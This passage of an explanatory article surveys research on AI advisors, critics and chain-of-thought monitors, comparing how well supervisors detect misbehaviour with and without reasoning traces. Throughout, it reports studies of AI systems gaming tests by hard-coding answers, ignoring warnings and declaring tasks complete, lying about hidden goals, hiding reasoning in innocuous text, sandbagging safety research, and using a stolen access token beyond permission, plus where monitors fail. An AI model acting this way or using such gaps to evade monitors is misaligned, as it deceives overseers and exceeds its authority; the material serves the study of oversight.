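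A stricter instruction, which required the executor to consult before its first edit even on simple tasks, produced a similar mix of gains and losses. With a version of this rule, Haiku's pass rate on a coding benchmark rose by about 7.5 points, but its accuracy on a web-browsing benchmark fell by about 4. Opus gained 7 to 10 points on tasks where it had been consulting too rarely, but lost about as much by consulting when no planning was needed.

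Anthropic's suggested instructions describe the advisor as most useful on the first call, before the approach is settled, but they have the executor find and read the relevant files before making that call. The Plan condition consults the advisor only once, before the executor has looked at anything, so its weak results don't necessarily contradict Anthropic's advice. Plan raised SWE-bench success by only 6 points, and its success on τ²-bench was slightly below that of the executor alone. In the date-parser run, an advisor consulted at the very start would have only the information that some dates crash a function. Two steps later, it would also have the information that all the failing dates lack an offset, and could raise the question of where those dates come from before the executor writes any code.

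The price of advice also matters. When Sowietzki and colleagues recalculated ARIA's SWE-bench table with advice priced five times as high, consultations fell from 2.78 to 1.55 per run and success fell from 48% to 29%, while the bill fell by only a quarter.

### Advice that the executor ignores

Even well-timed advice helps only if the executor acts on it. Sowietzki and colleagues had a model assign one main cause to each failed run. It attributed 58% of the remaining SWE-bench failures under ARIA to the executor ignoring relevant advice, compared with 16% under Random, 47% under Heuristic and 71% under Always with ten calls.

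Ignored advice rose in number as well as share, so the rising share isn't just a side effect of solving other problems. ARIA left 78 failures in 150 SWE-bench runs, and the executor had ignored advice in about 45 of them. Random left 108 failures, and the executor had ignored advice in only about 17. Failures to check the work properly fell from 70 with Random to 26 with ARIA.

Better placement rescued 30 additional runs, but it also produced more runs in which the executor ignored the advisor. This is probably partly because of where ARIA puts its advice. Executors on SWE-bench were most likely to ignore advice at delivery, where they did so 36 to 40% of the time, and delivery is also where a review had the clearest benefit. By then the executor has a finished solution and perhaps passing tests, and following the advice would mean reopening the work. On τ²-bench, where most of the advice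 came mid-conversation, the rate stayed below 7%.

Some of the 45 runs would have failed even if the executor had followed all the advice. If all 45 had succeeded, the pair would have solved 78% of the tasks, well above the 62% that the stronger model solved alone. Some of the ignored advice was presumably wrong, incomplete, or impossible for the executor to carry out.

The 58% also depends on the model that assigned the causes, which was the same model as the advisor. Human reviewers agreed with its label in 35 of 40 sampled runs, but in only 7 of the 10 from ARIA. They did confirm that in every sampled run where the advisor warned in its last message that the work was off track, the executor received the warning, corrected nothing and declared the task complete.

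To prevent this, Anthropic suggests instructing the executor to give the advice serious weight and warning it that "a passing self-test is not evidence the advice is wrong". The executor may depart from the advice if a step fails in practice or a primary source contradicts it. The warning would suit the date-parser executor, whose twelve passing tests have no bearing on a question about Tokyo. Anthropic's published tests measure whole blocks of instructions, so the effect of this guidance alone is unknown. Developers can also train executors to seek help and act on it, or train advisors to give advice that executors use.

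### When the agent always follows the critic

An agent can avoid the uptake problem by carrying out whatever the critic proposes. *Selective Critique for Cost-Aware LLM Agents in Long-Horizon Decision Making* (Park, Im and Kwon, 2026) tested such a design, SAG, in simulated environments that list the permitted actions at every step, such as ALFWorld, a text version of household chores. The critic reads the recent history, the executor's reasoning and the list of actions, which is close to the full view. It then names the action the agent takes.

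SAG calls the critic only when the executor seems unsure. The executor writes its reasoning, and a program uses the model's word probabilities to work out how likely it is to choose each permitted action. Two numbers summarize the result. The normalized entropy $\bar{H}$ is 0 when all the probability is on one action and 1 when it is spread evenly. The margin $m$ is the difference between the log-probabilities of the top two actions. The agent calls the critic if

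$$\bar{H} + \mathbb{1}[m < 0.2] > 0.4$$

where the second term is 1 if the margin is below 0.2 and 0 otherwise. A near-tie therefore always triggers a call, since a margin below 0.2 means that the favourite is less than about 1.2 times as likely as the runner-up.

This rule assumes that a model is unsure when it is wrong. Sowietzki and colleagues doubted this, citing evidence that language models judge their own confidence poorly, so they designed ARIA around visible events. Some of Park and colleagues' results support the doubt. In the first third of the ALFWorld episodes, the average uncertainty score was 1.15 in successful runs and 1.13 in failed ones. The averages separated only after the executor had trained on its own successes. SAG also needs access to word probabilities, which Sowietzki and colleagues did not have for their Gemini models.

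On ALFWorld, an executor with 7 billion parameters (a rough measure of a model's size) succeeded in 25.4% of episodes alone. With a 14-billion-parameter critic from the same Qwen2.5 family it reached 82.1%, while the 14B model working alone reached 77.2%. The gap recovered is

$$\frac{82.1 - 25.4}{77.2 - 25.4} \approx 1.09$$

so the supervised executor beat its own supervisor.

Critique accounts for only part of this, because SAG also retrains the executor after every ten successes. But the same training without a critic reached only 30 to 33%, so the critic was essential. It seems to provide successes for the executor to learn from. As the executor improved, its calls to the critic fell from 2.85 per episode early on to 1.10 near the end.

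The critic hardly needed to be stronger than the executor. With a 3B critic, the 7B executor scored 76.9%, although the 3B model alone scored only 21.6%. Replacing the 3B critic with the 14B one added just 5.2 points. Most of the improvement therefore can't come from a stronger model's ability. It may come from a second look at an uncertain choice among a short list of options. A software task like the date parser offers no such list, so a weak critic would probably help much less there.

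Park and colleagues also ran executors of several sizes, each with a critic of the same size. The table shows each executor's success without and with selective critique.

| Size of both models | ALFWorld | BabyAI-Text | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 21.6% → 69.4% | 34.0% → 61.8% | 10.9% → 34.2% |
| 7B | 25.4% → 78.3% | 38.1% → 70.0% | 13.2% → 37.0% |
| 14B | 77.2% → 82.1% | 53.3% → 76.3% | 18.9% → 45.7% |
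| 32B | 79.1% → 87.2% | 61.7% → 82.8% | 25.3% → 48.1% |

The gain on ALFWorld falls sharply once the executor can do most of the tasks alone. On WebShop, a simulated online shop where even the largest executor fails three times out of four, the gain stays between 23 and 27 points at every size. This suggests that the gain from critique depends on how much room the executor has to improve, as well as on the difference in ability between the two models.

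Calling the critic at every step used about five times as many tokens on ALFWorld as calling it selectively, and usually gave worse results. The size of the gap is unclear because Park and colleagues report 62.0% and 74.8% in separate comparisons for what looks like the same 7B set-up, against 78.3% with selective calls. For the 32B model on BabyAI-Text, calling the critic at every step did better, at 86.2% compared with 82.8%.

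### When a critic makes the work worse

An agent that always follows its critic also acts on the critic's mistakes. Even an agent that is free to ignore criticism can revise a good answer into a worse one. Panigrahi, Videnović and Brbić (2026) tested this in *HEUREKABENCH* with an agent that answers open-ended research questions by analysing biological data. A judge model scored each answer from 1 to 5 against the published findings. One version of the agent had a critic review the finished analysis, and another had a critic review the initial plan.

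With OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B running the agent, the final critic raised the average score over 50 questions from 2.08 to 2.40. With Qwen3-235B-Thinking, the average fell slightly, from 1.85 to 1.73. Qwen's 33 weakest answers improved a little, from 1.20 to 1.48, but its 13 middling answers fell from 2.66 to 2.09 and its four best from 4.67 to 3.64.

Some of that pattern could be luck. Panigrahi and colleagues grouped the questions by their scores in one run without a critic. An agent's answers vary from run to run, so questions with unusually high or low scores in that run would tend to score closer to their average in the next, even without a critic. Four questions are also very few. But the same effect should also have lowered the scores of GPT-OSS's four best answers, which instead rose slightly with the final critic. The damage to Qwen's good answers is plausible, but the test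 doesn't establish how large it is.

The result for the plan-stage critic is more reliable because it is an average over all the questions, so lucky and unlucky scores roughly cancel out. Reviewing the plan lowered GPT-OSS's average score from 2.08 to 1.92 and Qwen's from 1.85 to 1.56. At that stage the critic sees the question and the plan but no results, much like an advisor that the executor consults before opening the date parser.

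## What information is lost when the reasoning is hidden?

If a supervisor can already answer its question from the rest of the record, it loses no information it needs when the reasoning trace is hidden. Anwar and colleagues use a mathematical model of monitoring to define exactly when this is true.

### When the output settles the question

The model has four parts: the prompt $X$, the reasoning trace $Z$, the output $O$, and the property $Y$ that the supervisor wants to know about, such as whether some code games its tests. They depend on one another as follows:

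$$X \to Z, \qquad (X, Z) \to O, \qquad (X, O) \to Y$$

The executor reads the prompt, writes its reasoning, and produces an output based on both. The property $Y$ depends on the prompt and the output, and the reasoning can affect $Y$ only by changing the output.

In symbols, their output monitor is $g(Y \mid X, O)$ and their chain-of-thought monitor, or reasoning monitor for short, is $m(Y \mid X, Z)$. Each gives a probability for every possible value of $Y$. Because it doesn't see the output, even an ideal reasoning monitor has to consider every output that might follow the trace, judge each one, and average the judgements by how likely each output is:

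$$m^*(Y \mid X, Z) = \mathbb{E}_{O \sim \pi(O \mid X, Z)}\big[\,g(Y \mid X, O)\,\big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the executor's actual behaviour, meaning the probability that it produces each output after a given prompt and trace.

Now suppose a supervisor has already read $X$ and $O$. Since $Y$ depends on nothing else, its probability stays the same whatever the trace contains, so $P(Y \mid X, O, Z) = P(Y \mid X, O)$. Mutual information, written $I$, measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If $H$ stands for the remaining uncertainty, then

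$$I(Y; Z \mid X, O) = H(Y \mid X, O) - H(Y \mid X, O, Z) = 0$$

An ideal supervisor, one that makes the best possible use of everything it reads, therefore gains nothing from the trace.

The same argument applies to an agent if $O$ stands for the whole trajectory, including every action and tool result. If the trajectory determines a property, such as whether the executor opened the office settings, an ideal supervisor can judge that property as well from the action view as from the full view.

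### Properties of the process

Anwar and colleagues doubt that their model covers properties of the process behind an output, or properties of the AI model itself, such as situational awareness (an AI model's grasp of its own circumstances). The same doubt applies to other things a supervisor might care about, such as why an executor acted as it did. An executor may hard-code a value to game the tests, or because it mistook the value for a constant. It may skip a check because it already knows the answer, or because it never considered the question. The actions can be identical whichever reason applies, so $I(Y; Z \mid X, O)$ can be above zero.

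The assumption can also fail for correctness. Whether the repaired date parser is right depends on how the Tokyo office records time, which can't be determined from the task or the code. A guess is more likely to be wrong than a fact the executor has looked up, so a trace showing that the executor guessed is evidence that the code is wrong, even for a supervisor that has read every line of it.

False reports raise the same problem. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines lying as making a statement that differs from what one believes, intending someone else to accept it. It treats accuracy separately, as whether beliefs match the facts. Suppose the date-parser executor had reported that its function now handles logs from every office. The report would be false, but it would be a lie only if the executor believed that the function couldn't handle them all.

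Some lies can be detected without the reasoning trace. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) call a knowing falsehood "contextual" if the transcript is enough to expose it, for example when a tool result contradicts the report. They call it "introspective" if the reader needs further knowledge about the model. In one test, a model with a hidden goal and a model without it both denied having it. With the reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, so a supervisor could not tell from them which model was lying. A classifier that read the models' internal activations could separate the two almost perfectly, so the activations contained information that the visible text did not.

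It helps to know which sort of property a published test measures. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, describe three sorts of evaluation from earlier work:

- An *outcome-property* evaluation asks about behaviour that researchers can label from the actions or outputs, such as cheating on an impossible coding task.
- A *process* evaluation asks whether the trace contains evidence of a valid route to a correct answer.
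- An *intervention* evaluation changes the input, perhaps by adding a hint, and asks whether the monitor can find evidence that the change influenced the model.

In an outcome-property evaluation, an ideal monitor that sees everything the labellers saw gains nothing from the trace. If a real monitor improves when given the trace, the trace has made existing evidence easier to use. That would still be a good reason to provide the trace, but a better monitor might achieve the same improvement without it.

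In a process evaluation, a correct answer is weak evidence that the steps leading to it were valid. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) finds that correct answers can come with invalid traces on synthetic school mathematics problems, where a program can check every step. A supervisor who sees the trace still may not know how the model reached its answer, because a model that writes invalid steps before a correct answer may have computed it in some other way.

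Intervention evaluations are also limited because nobody can observe what the same run would have done without the hint. Suppose a model gives the hinted answer in 50% of runs with the hint and 20% without it. The hint must have caused at least 60% of the hinted answers, but the data don't show which ones. If a monitor detects the hint's influence in 60% of the hinted answers, its detection rate on the answers the hint caused could be anywhere from 33% to 100%, under the bounds that Fu and colleagues derive. Even with the full reasoning visible, it can therefore remain unclear whether the hint caused a particular answer.

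A trace can also misrepresent the process. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, list three ways this happens: the model may justify an answer it had already settled on, need the extra computation but write words that don't reflect it, or hide its real reasoning in its choice of words. However, Fu and colleagues point out that a trace can be useful evidence without being a faithful explanation. The sentence about UTC gives a supervisor good reason to check the time zones, whether or not that sentence caused the edit.

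### A hundred runs that report success

An invented example shows how the value of the trace depends on the rest of the record. An executor reports success on 100 tasks like the date parser, but 20 of those runs rest on a wrong assumption. An ideal supervisor must judge each run sound or faulty. For simplicity, the example assumes that sound runs never look faulty and that the final outputs don't show which runs are faulty.

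In the output view, the supervisor's best policy is to call every run sound, which is right for 80 of the 100 runs. The tool logs expose 15 of the 20 faulty runs, so in the action view the supervisor is right 95 times. The reasoning traces expose 3 of the remaining 5, so in the full view it is right 98 times. In the last 2 faulty runs, the executor made the wrong assumption without writing it down, so no supervisor could detect the fault from the record.

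The trace adds only 3 correct verdicts here because the logs are good. Suppose instead that the logs record the executor's commands but few of the results, and expose only 5 faulty runs. Suppose also that the traces still expose 60% of the faulty runs that the logs miss, as they did before (3 of 5).

| Faulty runs exposed by the logs | Output view | Action view | Full view | Added by the trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
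| 15 of 20 | 80 | 95 | 98 | 3 |
| 5 of 20 | 80 | 85 | 94 | 9 |
| None | 80 | 80 | 92 | 12 |

The traces expose faulty runs at the same rate in all three rows, but they add four times as much when the logs are useless as when they are good. Their contribution also depends on how much they overlap with the logs. If the traces had exposed 12 faulty runs that were all among the 15 that the logs revealed, the full view would have stayed at 95.

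Accuracy can understate the loss. With good logs, hiding the traces leads to only 3 fewer correct verdicts per 100, but the share of faulty runs that the supervisor catches falls from 90% to 75%. Accuracy also doesn't reflect suspicions too weak to change a verdict. Once the supervisor has caught 15 faulty runs from good logs, about 6% of the remaining runs are faulty. If a trace raised that probability to 30% for one run, an ideal supervisor would still call the run sound, so its accuracy would not change. An advisor could use that suspicion to recommend a check, so it may lose more than a monitor when the reasoning is hidden.

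### How much the reasoning could add

Anwar and colleagues define uplift, $\delta$, as the accuracy of an ideal reasoning monitor minus the accuracy of an ideal monitor that reads only the prompt. They prove that

$$0 \le \delta \le \sqrt{2\, I(Y; Z \mid X)}$$

with the information in nats, a unit equal to about 1.44 bits. If the trace contains no information about $Y$ beyond what the prompt already gives, the uplift is zero.

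This bound compares the prompt and trace with the prompt alone, so it doesn't measure what a supervisor loses if it can still see the output. For example, an executor might write "I'll hard-code the two test answers" in its trace and then do so. Someone who read only the prompt could not have known this, so the uplift from the trace may be large. But the hard-coded answers are also in the code, so a supervisor that reads it carefully doesn't need the trace. Davies and Bearman use "uplift" for the improvement over a monitor that sees only the actions, which is closer to what an outside supervisor loses.

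The proof also works with the action view as the baseline, but the bound is often much higher than the actual improvement. In the 100-run example with good logs, the traces add about 0.10 nats to what the supervisor knows from the actions. The bound then allows an improvement of up to 44 percentage points, while the actual improvement is 3.

Anwar and colleagues also calculate how much information a monitor needs to reach a given accuracy. For a yes-or-no question with even odds, a reasoning monitor needs at least 0.12 bits from the trace to be right 70% of the time, 0.53 bits for 90% and 0.92 bits for 99%, which is close to the 1 bit that would settle the question.

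A trace can contain a lot of information about the output and still have none about the property of interest. Under their assumptions,

$$\underbrace{I(O; Z \mid X)}_{\text{all the trace reveals about the output}} = \underbrace{I(Y; Z \mid X)}_{\text{the part that bears on } Y} + \underbrace{I(O; Z \mid X, Y)}_{\text{the rest}}$$

Anwar and colleagues trained models with a reward for writing traces that reveal more about their outputs. Fu and colleagues object that this reward can also encourage models to include information irrelevant to the property a monitor is looking for. For example, a trace might describe a program's function names and layout in detail without revealing whether the program cheats. The reward mostly helped monitors in the experiments, but the equation does not guarantee that it will.

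### Why real monitors fall short of the ideal

A real reasoning monitor has to approximate both parts of the ideal calculation. It has its own expectation, $q$, of which outputs will follow a trace, and its own way, $v$, of judging those outputs. Anwar and colleagues show that its total error, $\epsilon$, is at most the sum of two terms:

$$\epsilon \le \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi(O \mid X, Z) \,\|\, q(O \mid X, Z))\big]}_{\text{information gap}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(g(Y \mid X, O) \,\|\, v(Y \mid X, O))\big]}_{\text{elicitation error}}$$

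KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two probability distributions match and grows as they differ. The accuracy lost is at most $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$.

In the date-parser run, a monitor that reads "I'll assume they are all UTC" might expect the executor to verify this next, but the executor goes straight to the edit. This mistake comes from the information gap. Another monitor might predict the edit correctly but fail to see that it could make some event times wrong by hours, which is an elicitation error. A supervisor with the full view can read the edit instead of predicting it, but still has to judge it and, if the question is about the process, interpret the trace.

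If the executor monitors its own reasoning, $q$ equals $\pi$ and the information gap disappears. Anwar and colleagues use this to explain an earlier finding that a model trained to hide its reasoning in innocent-looking text was its own best monitor. But they expect elicitation error to matter more for current models, which have limited ability to hide reasoning this way. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) provides some support for this. It tested whether one model could solve problems with the help of another's reasoning, and complete traces often worked, although they may simply have contained the answer.

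The information gap could grow as reasoning becomes harder to read. Davies and Bearman note that an OpenAI report on misbehaving agents printed plain-language interpretations beside the agents' own reasoning. OpenAI has also reported a substantial decrease in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, which can do many more tasks without written reasoning. When an agent writes no reasoning, even a supervisor with full access sees only its actions.

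Familiarity with its own reasoning doesn't make a model a good judge of its own work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate code patches the models had just written. Models rated a randomly chosen working patch above a randomly chosen failing one 99% of the time when they saw the patches in a new conversation, but only 89% of the time when they rated each patch in the same response that produced it. The bias came from the patch's position in the model's own turn, and telling a model that it had written the patch did not produce the bias.

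A fresh copy of the executor might therefore read the executor's reasoning well without being so lenient. But it would have the same gaps in knowledge, so a stronger supervisor from another company may be more useful, even if the reasoning is harder for it to interpret.

### When a reasoning monitor beats an output monitor

In Anwar and colleagues' model, an ideal output monitor is always at least as accurate as an ideal reasoning monitor. Its advantage is at most $\sqrt{2\, I(Y; O \mid X, Z)}$, and can be large only if many different outputs could follow the trace and the property depends on which one does. In their example, a trace describes a correct recursive algorithm but doesn't specify how the code passes a large matrix from one call to the next, which might determine whether the program runs out of memory and crashes.

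Seeing a model's code also helps when its reasoning doesn't match what it does. In one training run, the executor had to remove nested items from a list-like structure. Its reasoning trace described a sensible general method, but its code hard-coded the answers to the two visible tests. The cheating was visible in the code, but the reasoning monitor, which couldn't see the code, found no sign of it.

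Real monitors can reverse this order, because information that exists in a text may be too hard to extract. The usual illustration, from *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020), is an encrypted message. It contains a great deal of information about the sender's plans, but a reader without the key or enormous computing power can't use any of it. *Usable information* measures only what a given class of readers, $\mathcal{V}$, can extract:

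$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(Y; Z \mid X) = \min_{h \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}[\ell(Y, h(X))] - \min_{h \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}[\ell(Y, h(X, Z))]$$

Here $\ell$ is a penalty for giving the true answer a low probability. The formula is the lowest average penalty any reader in the class can achieve from the prompt alone, minus the lowest any of them can achieve from the prompt and the trace together. Replacing $Z$ with $O$ gives the usable information in the output.

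Computation can increase usable information even though it creates no new information in the ordinary sense. A long patch may contain one altered default whose consequences take several steps to work out. If the executor worked them out in its trace, a weak monitor can just read the result. Call the usable information in the trace $U_Z$ and the usable information in the output $U_O$. Anwar and colleagues prove that a practical reasoning monitor beats a practical output monitor by at least $\gamma$, in average penalty, if

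$$U_Z - U_O \ge s_Z + s_O + \gamma$$

where $s_Z$ and $s_O$ are the amounts by which the two monitors fall short of the best readers in their class. In other words, the trace has to be easier to use by a wide enough margin to cover the monitors' own shortcomings. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a reasoning monitor can win by less.

A stronger supervisor can infer more from the output alone, so it should need the reasoning trace less than a weaker supervisor does when the output is enough to determine the property being checked. But even a strong supervisor can't recover a fact about the reasoning process that left no evidence in the agent's actions. Measured detection rates mix these two effects unless the researchers choose the property carefully.

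### Why more text can make a supervisor worse

An ideal supervisor never does worse with the trace, because it can ignore whatever doesn't help, but real models can't always do this. In a single case, usable information can be negative. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) explains that a negative value means the reader would have done better without the input.

A persuasive trace can mislead a monitor. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, trained the small model Llama 3 8B to prefer certain choices, such as a later, larger reward over an immediate one. They then gave it written principles that required the opposite. The model increasingly broke the principles and wrote plausible justifications for doing so. A copy of the model without this training served as the monitor. It correctly flagged some answers as violations when it saw only the principles and the answer,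 but approved those same answers when it also saw the reasoning.

These traces may have been faithful. Howe and Carroll stress that a trace can accurately record biased reasoning and still mislead its reader. A more capable monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, was misled in at most 2 of about 60 cases. This is encouraging for supervisors stronger than their executors, though a stronger executor might also write more convincing justifications.

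The length of the reasoning may be a problem too. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that models often did worse on longer inputs even when the added text was only blank space. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, disputes this for tasks that only require finding facts in a text. A model with 1.5 billion parameters found the right number at least 96% of the time in up to 32,000 tokens of neutral text. Its accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% when the surrounding text consisted of statements in the same format, some with a different number for the same item. However, Liu also found that blank padding could hurt performance on general-knowledge questions, so length may still matter for tasks that need more than retrieval.

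Liu tested only small models on a simple task, but reasoning traces contain many competing statements. An executor may write that the dates are probably in local time, then that they might be UTC, then revise that again before it edits anything. The supervisor has to work out which statement the executor acted on. Larger models also have trouble with long inputs. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) reports that four flagship models gave up or answered wrongly on long searches well before they reached their context limits, even on fairly easy questions. A developer could summarize the trace before passing it on, but the summary might leave out a remark as brief as the one about UTC.

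## How much harder is it to detect misbehaviour without the reasoning?

In tests published in 2026, monitors that couldn't see the reasoning lost anywhere from very little to nearly all of their ability to detect what they were looking for. The loss was small when the executor's answer or actions revealed the same thing as its reasoning, and largest when the monitor had to work out what had influenced the executor.

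### A large monitor and much smaller models

Wang and colleagues compared the three views mainly on looped language models, which run each token through the same layers several times and so can do more computation before writing anything. The monitor was Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary model with 27 billion parameters. The looped models in the main experiments, from the Ouro family, have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, so a stronger model was supervising weaker ones.

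Each test added something to the prompt that could change the model's answer. In five tasks it was the correct answer, presented as the user's guess. In the other three it was relevant information, such as a user's preference or an extra fact about a legal case. The monitor had to decide whether the model had relied on the addition. Following a correct guess isn't really misbehaviour, but a monitor would need the same skill to notice that an executor had copied an answer or deferred to someone it shouldn't have.

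As in other tests with hints, researchers can calculate only the smallest share of correct answers that the addition must have caused. Wang and colleagues divide the share that the monitor flags by this minimum:

$$\text{score} = \min\left(\frac{\text{share flagged}}{\text{smallest share caused by the addition}},\ 1\right)$$

If the addition caused at least 60% of the correct answers, a monitor that flags 30% of the correct answers scores 50%. False alarms don't lower the score, and a monitor that flagged every answer would get 100%.

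These are the scores for the 2.6B model at its default setting of four loops:

| Task | Addition to the prompt | Final answer only | Reasoning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Information | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Knowledge | Information | 80% | 99% | 100% |
| Preference | Information | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Health | User's guess | 4% | 55% | 57% |
| Safety | User's guess | 4% | 28% | 32% |
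| Engineering | User's guess | 14% | 56% | 61% |
| Logic | User's guess | 1% | 73% | 83% |
| Science | User's guess | 5% | 66% | 65% |
| Average | | 36% | 72% | 75% |

Hiding the reasoning cut the average detection rate from 75% to 36%, but few tasks were close to that average. When the addition was information, the final answer usually mentioned it, and the detection rate fell by at most 20 percentage points. When the addition was a guess, the final answer almost never mentioned it, so the monitor had very little evidence to use, even though it was ten times the size of the model it monitored.

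Wang and colleagues call the first of these views "action-only", but the tasks involve no tools, so the only action is the final answer and this is the output view. (One passage in the paper describes this monitor as reading the reasoning too, but that doesn't fit the appendix, which explains the monitor's low scores in terms of the final answers.) An agent's tool calls would give a monitor more evidence, so these figures probably overstate how much a monitor with the action view would lose by not seeing the reasoning.

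Wang and colleagues attribute this to final answers leaving out links that the model states in its reasoning. In one example, the 1.4B model had to choose a morning routine for a user who likes the start of the day to run "on autopilot". With four loops, it gave a 156-token final answer explaining how its choice suited that preference. With six or eight loops, it answered only "A", although the prompt had asked for some explanation and the model still discussed the preference in its reasoning. Across the whole preference task, the score from the final answer alone fell from 46% with four loops to 3% with eight, while the score from the reasoning stayed at 100%. Wang and colleagues chose their examples to illustrate the pattern, and other runs of the same prompts don't always show it.

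The loss isn't peculiar to looped models. The same monitor also read six ordinary reasoning models, with these average scores:

| Model | Final answer only | Reasoning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 33.3% | 66.1% | 56.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 44.9% | 70.3% | 65.8% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 63.5% | 72.5% | 76.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 29.5% | 67.2% | 63.1% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 48.6% | 76.9% | 74.4% |
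| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 47.3% | 73.4% | 65.8% |

Showing the monitor the reasoning as well as the final answer raised its score by 13 to 34 points. The gain was smallest for Gemma because its final answers already revealed the most. On the health task, the monitor scored 80% from Gemma's final answers alone and 1% from those of GPT-OSS. The loss from hiding the reasoning therefore depends partly on how much the executor explains in its ordinary output.

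For five of the six models, the monitor scored lower with both the reasoning and the final answer than with the reasoning alone. A final answer that presents its conclusion as independently reached might lead a monitor to drop a correct suspicion. The monitor might also have dropped some false alarms, which this score doesn't measure. The drop for the largest model may come from a copying error. Its law and science scores in the last column are identical to two decimal places. If the law score should be near 100%, the model's average would be about 74%.

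### A monitor that is weaker than the model it watches

In the tests reported in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol monitored the more capable GPT-6 Astra. The monitor had to answer questions such as whether a hint had changed an answer, which steps had led to a solution, and whether a program cheated on its tests. OpenAI's action-only monitor reads tool calls, their results, and final outputs, so it has the action view.

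OpenAI scores a monitor by multiplying its detection rate by the share of runs without misbehaviour that it lets through, so a monitor that flags everything scores zero. A monitor with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate scores $0.90 \times 0.95 = 0.855$.

On average, monitors that read the reasoning, with or without the actions, did substantially better than those that read only the actions. The monitor was weaker than the agent, so this result may overstate how much a stronger supervisor would lose without the reasoning. But the near-zero scores from Ouro's final answers suggest that even a much more capable monitor doesn't make up for missing evidence.

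OpenAI expects monitors to catch many kinds of severe misbehaviour from the actions alone. In one case its monitor flagged, a user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret access token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. A supervisor with the action view could see both what Astra did and that it had no permission to do it. OpenAI's example of misbehaviour that is hard to detect from actions alone is a model that deliberately does badly at a piece of safety research. Its actions could look just like those of a model that tried and failed.

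A test by the UK's AI Security Institute, also reported in the system card, falls between the two. In simulated security exercises, Astra often asked the user before taking some actions, and sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages. A supervisor who saw only the actions could take this for a misunderstanding, but in some runs the raw reasoning showed that Astra had recognized the messages as automated. Going ahead is a problem in either case, but a developer would respond differently to a model that misread the messages than to one that knew they were automated and went ahead anyway.

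Reading the reasoning can also cause false alarms. Some of OpenAI's coding tasks are impossible to complete honestly, and they test whether the monitor can tell when a model has cheated. In some honest runs, GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning described shortcuts the model had tried and then undone, and the monitor treated these as signs of cheating. A monitor that reads only the reasoning can also miss facts elsewhere in the record. In a test of whether the agent had consent for its actions, the user gave some approvals in a later message, which that monitor couldn't see.

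On average, hiding the reasoning lowers Astra's scores less than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra scored lower than Sol in the full view at most output lengths, and higher in the action view. Part of the improvement in the action view is real, because Astra's final answers more often acknowledged a hint or a patient's opinion that had influenced them. But on one sabotage test, Astra scored higher because it hid confidential figures less carefully than Sol did. Astra's reasoning reveals less than Sol's mostly because its traces are shorter, with more of them empty or nearly empty.

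### Different monitors, same reasoning

Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *OwlSight*, gave several monitors the same 15,971 reasoning traces, covering eleven kinds of behaviour such as deception, leaks of private data and cheating on tests. They used OpenAI's scoring rule, multiplied by 100. When given a precise description of what to look for, the general-purpose models had average scores ranging from 39.0 (DeepSeek-v4) to 68.3 (Qwen3.8-Flash). A monitor that caught 62% of the traces containing the behaviour and wrongly flagged 38% of the others would score about 39, and one that caught 83% and wrongly flagged 17% would score about 68.

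OwlSight, a 4-billion-parameter model that Yan and colleagues trained for the task, had the best average, 69.6. It splits long traces into overlapping windows, scores each one and averages the two highest scores. This should help with a trace like the date-parser executor's, where the important remark is one short sentence. Training on similar material gave OwlSight an advantage over the general models, but its result shows that a small monitor can read reasoning well.

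Scores also depended on how the question was worded. When Yan and colleagues asked about broad categories such as "privacy leakage" instead of specific behaviours, the best average score among the general-purpose models fell to 55.1, while OwlSight still scored 66.8. For cheating on tests, Qwen3.8-Flash dropped from 40.6 to 2.8 and GPT-5.6 Luna rose from 11.4 to 57.6. Some of these changes may have little to do with how well the models understood the traces, because each monitor used a single alarm threshold for all eleven categories, and a threshold that doesn't suit a category can push the score for that category close to zero.

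For some categories, Yan and colleagues took the correct verdicts from the traces themselves, so the test there measures how well a monitor reads a trace and can't show whether the trace is truthful. The test also has no condition in which the monitor can't see the reasoning.

In a smaller check of the effect of monitor strength, Wang and colleagues replaced their monitor on the logic task with GPT-5.6 Sol and then GPT-6 Sol. All three gave the same verdict more than 90% of the time. A stronger monitor would apparently have changed little there, probably because the user's guess either appeared in the trace or didn't. None of these studies varies the strength of the monitor both with and without the reasoning, so it is unclear how quickly the loss from hiding the reasoning shrinks as monitors improve.

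### What the reasoning can leave out

A supervisor with the full view can still miss things, because the trace may fail in three ways:

- *Faithfulness* is whether the trace reflects the computation that actually produced the answer. The date-parser executor's trace would be unfaithful if it said the executor had chosen UTC because the server uses it, when the executor had really just fallen back on a common default.
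- *Legibility* is whether a reader can follow the text. An executor might note the same assumption in a private shorthand.
- *Coverage* is whether the trace includes the reasoning that matters. An executor might assume UTC and write nothing about it.

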